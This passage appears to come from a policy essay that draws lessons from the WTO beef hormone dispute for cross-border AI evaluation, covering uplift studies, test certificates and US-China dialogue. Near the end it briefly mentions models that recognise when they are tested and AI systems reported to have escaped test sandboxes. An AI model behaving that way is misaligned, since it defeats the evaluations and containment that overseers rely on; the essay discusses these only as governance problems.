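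The EU banned meat from cattle that had received any of six growth hormones. The US and Canada challenged the ban in 1996. In January 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals in such disputes, ruled that the EU hadn't based its ban on a risk assessment.

The judges said that a risk must be "ascertainable". Science can never prove that a substance will never cause harm, and this theoretical uncertainty isn't enough to justify a ban. But the judges also rejected any minimum size for a risk. The treaty refers to the "potential" for harm, which they took to mean that harm must be possible, not probable. A government may therefore act on a very small risk if it can show that the risk exists.

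The EU's evidence fell short because most of it didn't examine the hormone residues left in meat. Its general studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but the studies that examined residues found them safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. One expert, Dr Lucier, estimated that the treated meat would cause about one case of breast cancer per million women. The judges noted that this could mean up to 371 cases in the EU, applying the rate to the whole population, including men. They gave the estimate little weight because it didn't come from research on residues in meat and the studies that did cover residues contradicted it, not because the estimated risk was small.

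The EU also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones. The judges agreed that a risk assessment may cover misuse and poor enforcement, because it concerns "human societies as they actually exist" as well as laboratories. But the EU hadn't assessed how likely or harmful such misuse was.

The US imposed trade sanctions worth $116.8 million a year in July 1999, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48* case page. In 2003 the EU adopted a new directive and said it now complied, but the US and Canada disagreed. The case returned to the WTO Appellate Body, which in 2008 criticised the lower panel for relying too much on the experts it found most convincing. A panel should decide whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support a government's risk assessment, not whether the assessment is correct. Respectable evidence can include a minority view.

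More data might not have ended the dispute in that second case, because the two sides were interpreting the same evidence with different assumptions. The EU believed that no dose of the hormone oestradiol was safe, while the US and Canada believed that there was a safe dose and that meat residues were below it. Dr Cogliano, an expert advising the panel, testified that the evidence had demonstrated neither view.

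The judges also accepted that a government that wants more protection may need to investigate different questions, so policy can legitimately affect the scope of a risk assessment. Schropp (2012) goes further and argues that some of an assessor's decisions involve subjective trade-offs that no outsider can review.

The 2008 ruling let the US keep its sanctions and the EU keep its ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. The two sides then negotiated over market access instead. A 2009 memorandum offered a duty-free quota, starting at 20,000 tonnes a year, for beef from cattle not given growth hormones (USTR, 2009). In 2019 the US obtained its own quota, set to grow from 18,500 to 35,000 tonnes, and agreed to close its trade case. The USTR's *United States and European Union Sign Breakthrough Agreement on U.S. Beef Access* (2019) mentions no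 agreement about the science.

American trade officials still complain that British food rules, and the UK's likely alignment with EU food rules, restrict trade "without furthering safety objectives", according to Agri-Pulse's *Annual trade barrier report reflects US trade pivot, offers clues on negotiations*.

### Provisional measures

Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement is for cases where the evidence is too thin for a proper risk assessment. A government may then restrict a product provisionally, under four conditions:

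- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The government bases the measure on whatever pertinent information is available.
- It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

In its 2008 ruling, the WTO Appellate Body explained that evidence is insufficient only when gaps in it prevent an adequate risk assessment. Scientific controversy alone doesn't meet this test, although one respected view can be enough to reveal such a gap. There must also be some evidence that the risk may exist. The government should be able to say what information is missing and how it plans to find it, but it doesn't have to guarantee an answer. In an emergency, it may act on limited information.

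Suppose a government applied the same conditions to AI and held back a new model because nobody had run an uplift study on it. It could cite a study in which the developer's previous model doubled novices' success, and would then commission a study of the new model and set a date for reviewing the restriction. A government that banned the model because AI might become self-aware would probably fail to meet the conditions, since it would have no pertinent information and no study to commission.

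The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 had mixed results against these conditions. Officials reviewed the restrictions within 18 days, but without published evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials had any pertinent information.

### What carries over to AI

The food treaty doesn't cover AI models, but several of its ideas could apply to them. Governments could require that a risk be ascertainable without setting a minimum probability, and let each country choose its own level of protection. The WTO Appellate Body held in 1998 that a government may base a measure under the treaty on a risk assessment by another country or an international organisation. A regulator in a small country could similarly act on an AISI study without building its own laboratory, as long as the study supported its action.

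Food is an easier subject in some ways. Oestradiol is the same molecule today as when the dispute began, so a study from the 1980s can still be relevant. Developers replace AI models within months and can change a model's tools or safeguards overnight. A useful certificate would therefore have to identify the exact version and settings the evaluator tested. Anyone can check that a released open-weight model is the one tested by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files, but for a closed model the regulator has to trust the developer or inspect its systems.

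Results can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. If researchers find a better way to draw out its abilities, last year's test may no longer be reassuring. An agreement to accept results would therefore need to give them expiry dates, which the old studies of hormone residues didn't need.

In the beef hormone dispute, the US and Canada declined to submit any assessment of MGA, one of the six hormones, because the material they knew of was proprietary and confidential. With almost no evidence available, the judges upheld the finding that the EU had no risk assessment for MGA. The EU therefore lost on this point partly because the US and Canada withheld information. An AI treaty with the same rule would reward countries whose developers share the least. It could avoid this by treating a refusal to share test results as a reason for provisional restrictions, much as Chinese courts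 may draw conclusions from a party's refusal to hand over data.

AI also lacks institutions that food has. Food regulators can refer to the Codex Alimentarius, a body of international standards, and a country that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the treaty. The Network's guidance contains no comparable limits for AI models. WTO members also had judges who could rule against them, although the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 after the US blocked new appointments. The US and China seem unlikely to give foreign judges power over their most advanced AI models.

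### A Chinese certificate and an American study

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to sell a large model in the EU and gives the AI Office a hypothetical official certificate that the model passed China's fixed tests. Of the model's 1,000 answers, 930 were acceptable. It refused 97% of the questions it should refuse and 3% of those it should answer.

The AI Office would learn from the certificate that the model refuses many harmful requests, at least in the language of the test. The individual answers would be more useful. If the question bank contained 2,000 questions and only the minimum of 450 on discrimination, the sample would include about 225 on that subject. The AI Office's own staff could mark the answers to those questions by EU standards. If ten failed, the failure rate would be 4.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 8%. The AI Office couldn't work out this rate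 from the overall score of 93%.

Even complete answers would provide little information about the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code must assess. The developer would need to run new tests for those risks under the Code's rules.

Suppose an American company offers a Chinese regulator an uplift study of its own model. With the model, 34 of 200 novices completed a virology task (17%), compared with 30 of 200 without it (15%). The difference is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 9. The company concludes that the model provides no significant uplift.

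The Chinese regulator could accept the figures and still reject that conclusion. An uplift of 15 points looks very unlikely, but one of 8 points is compatible with the data. Chinese officials haven't said how much uplift they would tolerate.

The comparison group raises a separate problem. The American volunteers without the model presumably searched the web in English, whereas Chinese novices would use other search engines and perhaps a Chinese open-weight model. The new model might add more in China than it did in the study if these tools are less helpful than the control group's search engine, or less if they are more helpful. So the regulator couldn't directly infer the model's effect in China from even an honest and careful study.

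| | Chinese certificate at the AI Office | American uplift study at a Chinese regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Useful as it stands | Signs that the model refuses common harmful requests | A rough upper limit on uplift for the American volunteers |
| Useful with the raw data | Answers on discrimination, privacy and other shared concerns, marked again by EU standards | Each volunteer's result and transcript, to check the analysis and find where the model helped |
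| To be redone | Tests for loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation and weapons; tests in European languages | The comparison with Chinese search engines and models; the 31 content risks and both refusal tests |
| Not a matter for testing | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Whether an uplift of up to nine points is acceptable |

In both cases the receiver gains more from the data than from the sender's conclusion. But the American company might have to remove details of the virology task from its transcripts that could help someone make a pathogen. The Chinese regulator then couldn't fully check whether the task resembled the real one.

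### Proposals for agreement

Joint testing addresses mistrust most directly, because each side can watch the test and keep a copy of the results. The Network's members have already tested open-weight models jointly. The main difficulty with closed models is access. Export controls like those on Anthropic's models would also shut out a European or Japanese tester without a licence. A joint testing agreement would therefore need standing permission for testers, which the US might be reluctant to give for the models that matter most.

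Governments could also agree on a trigger and leave the response to each country. For example, they might promise to notify each other whenever a study measures an uplift above ten percentage points, after which one country could restrict the model and another could just warn hospitals. They wouldn't have to agree on a standard or burden of proof. But a trigger only works if somebody runs the test, and most of the five governments don't require developers to run uplift studies, so a country could comply with the agreement without ever testing a model.

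Chance could also lead two countries to contradictory findings. Suppose each runs a study with 200 people per group, and 15% of novices succeed without the model. If the true uplift were exactly at the ten-point trigger, the two studies would fall on opposite sides of it about half the time. At a true uplift of 14 points, they would still disagree more than a quarter of the time. The countries could avoid this by pooling their data before comparing the result with the trigger.

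Another option is to accredit the testers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers. Fees from companies that opted in would fund it. Government institutes also test some models, so the proposal overstates the problem when it describes safety claims as relying "entirely" on tests by companies or the vendors they choose. But assigning auditors would prevent developers from picking lenient ones, which would give foreign regulators more reason to trust the results.

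The main objection to accreditation is that it shows an evaluator is competent and independent, but not that its test measures what the receiving country needs to know. An accredited American auditor could run the virology study flawlessly, but a Chinese regulator would still need a different comparison group. The US government would also oversee the auditors, which might reassure the EU more than China.

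Article 4 of the SPS Agreement offers a more ambitious model. An importing country must accept another country's food safety measures as equivalent, even if they differ from its own, when the exporting country objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's level of protection. The importer can ask for access to inspect and test. A similar rule for AI would let each government keep its own standard and put the burden of proof on the exporter. But the importer would need a definite level of protection. The EU lets developers write their own risk tiers, so an American developer would have no fixed European level to match.

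Cooperation between the US and China would have to begin with much less. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk category they tracked except privacy. But they collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on a Biden order that President Trump has since revoked. Two countries can also worry about the same risk without testing for it in the same way. For example, the study finds strong overlap on transparency to users, citing both NIST's risk framework and China's TC260-003, but a developer that followed NIST's voluntary advice could still omit the specific disclosures in the Chinese text.

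At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges that wouldn't require China or the United States to accept binding limits. According to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily, his topics included how to evaluate loss of control, how to test models that recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes (isolated test environments) that a model can't escape. Both governments have reason to care about these problems, since TC260 and American agencies have each written about AI systems that escaped from tests.

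James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was more sceptical at the same event. He said arms control was the wrong framework for now, because the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. He considered standards, principles and guidelines more realistic. His objection is strong against a treaty that limits models, because each side would need data to verify compliance, but weaker against an exchange about sandboxes, because engineers can explain how to build one without revealing what any model did inside it. They would still have to leave out some details, since an attacker could use a complete design to look for gaps.
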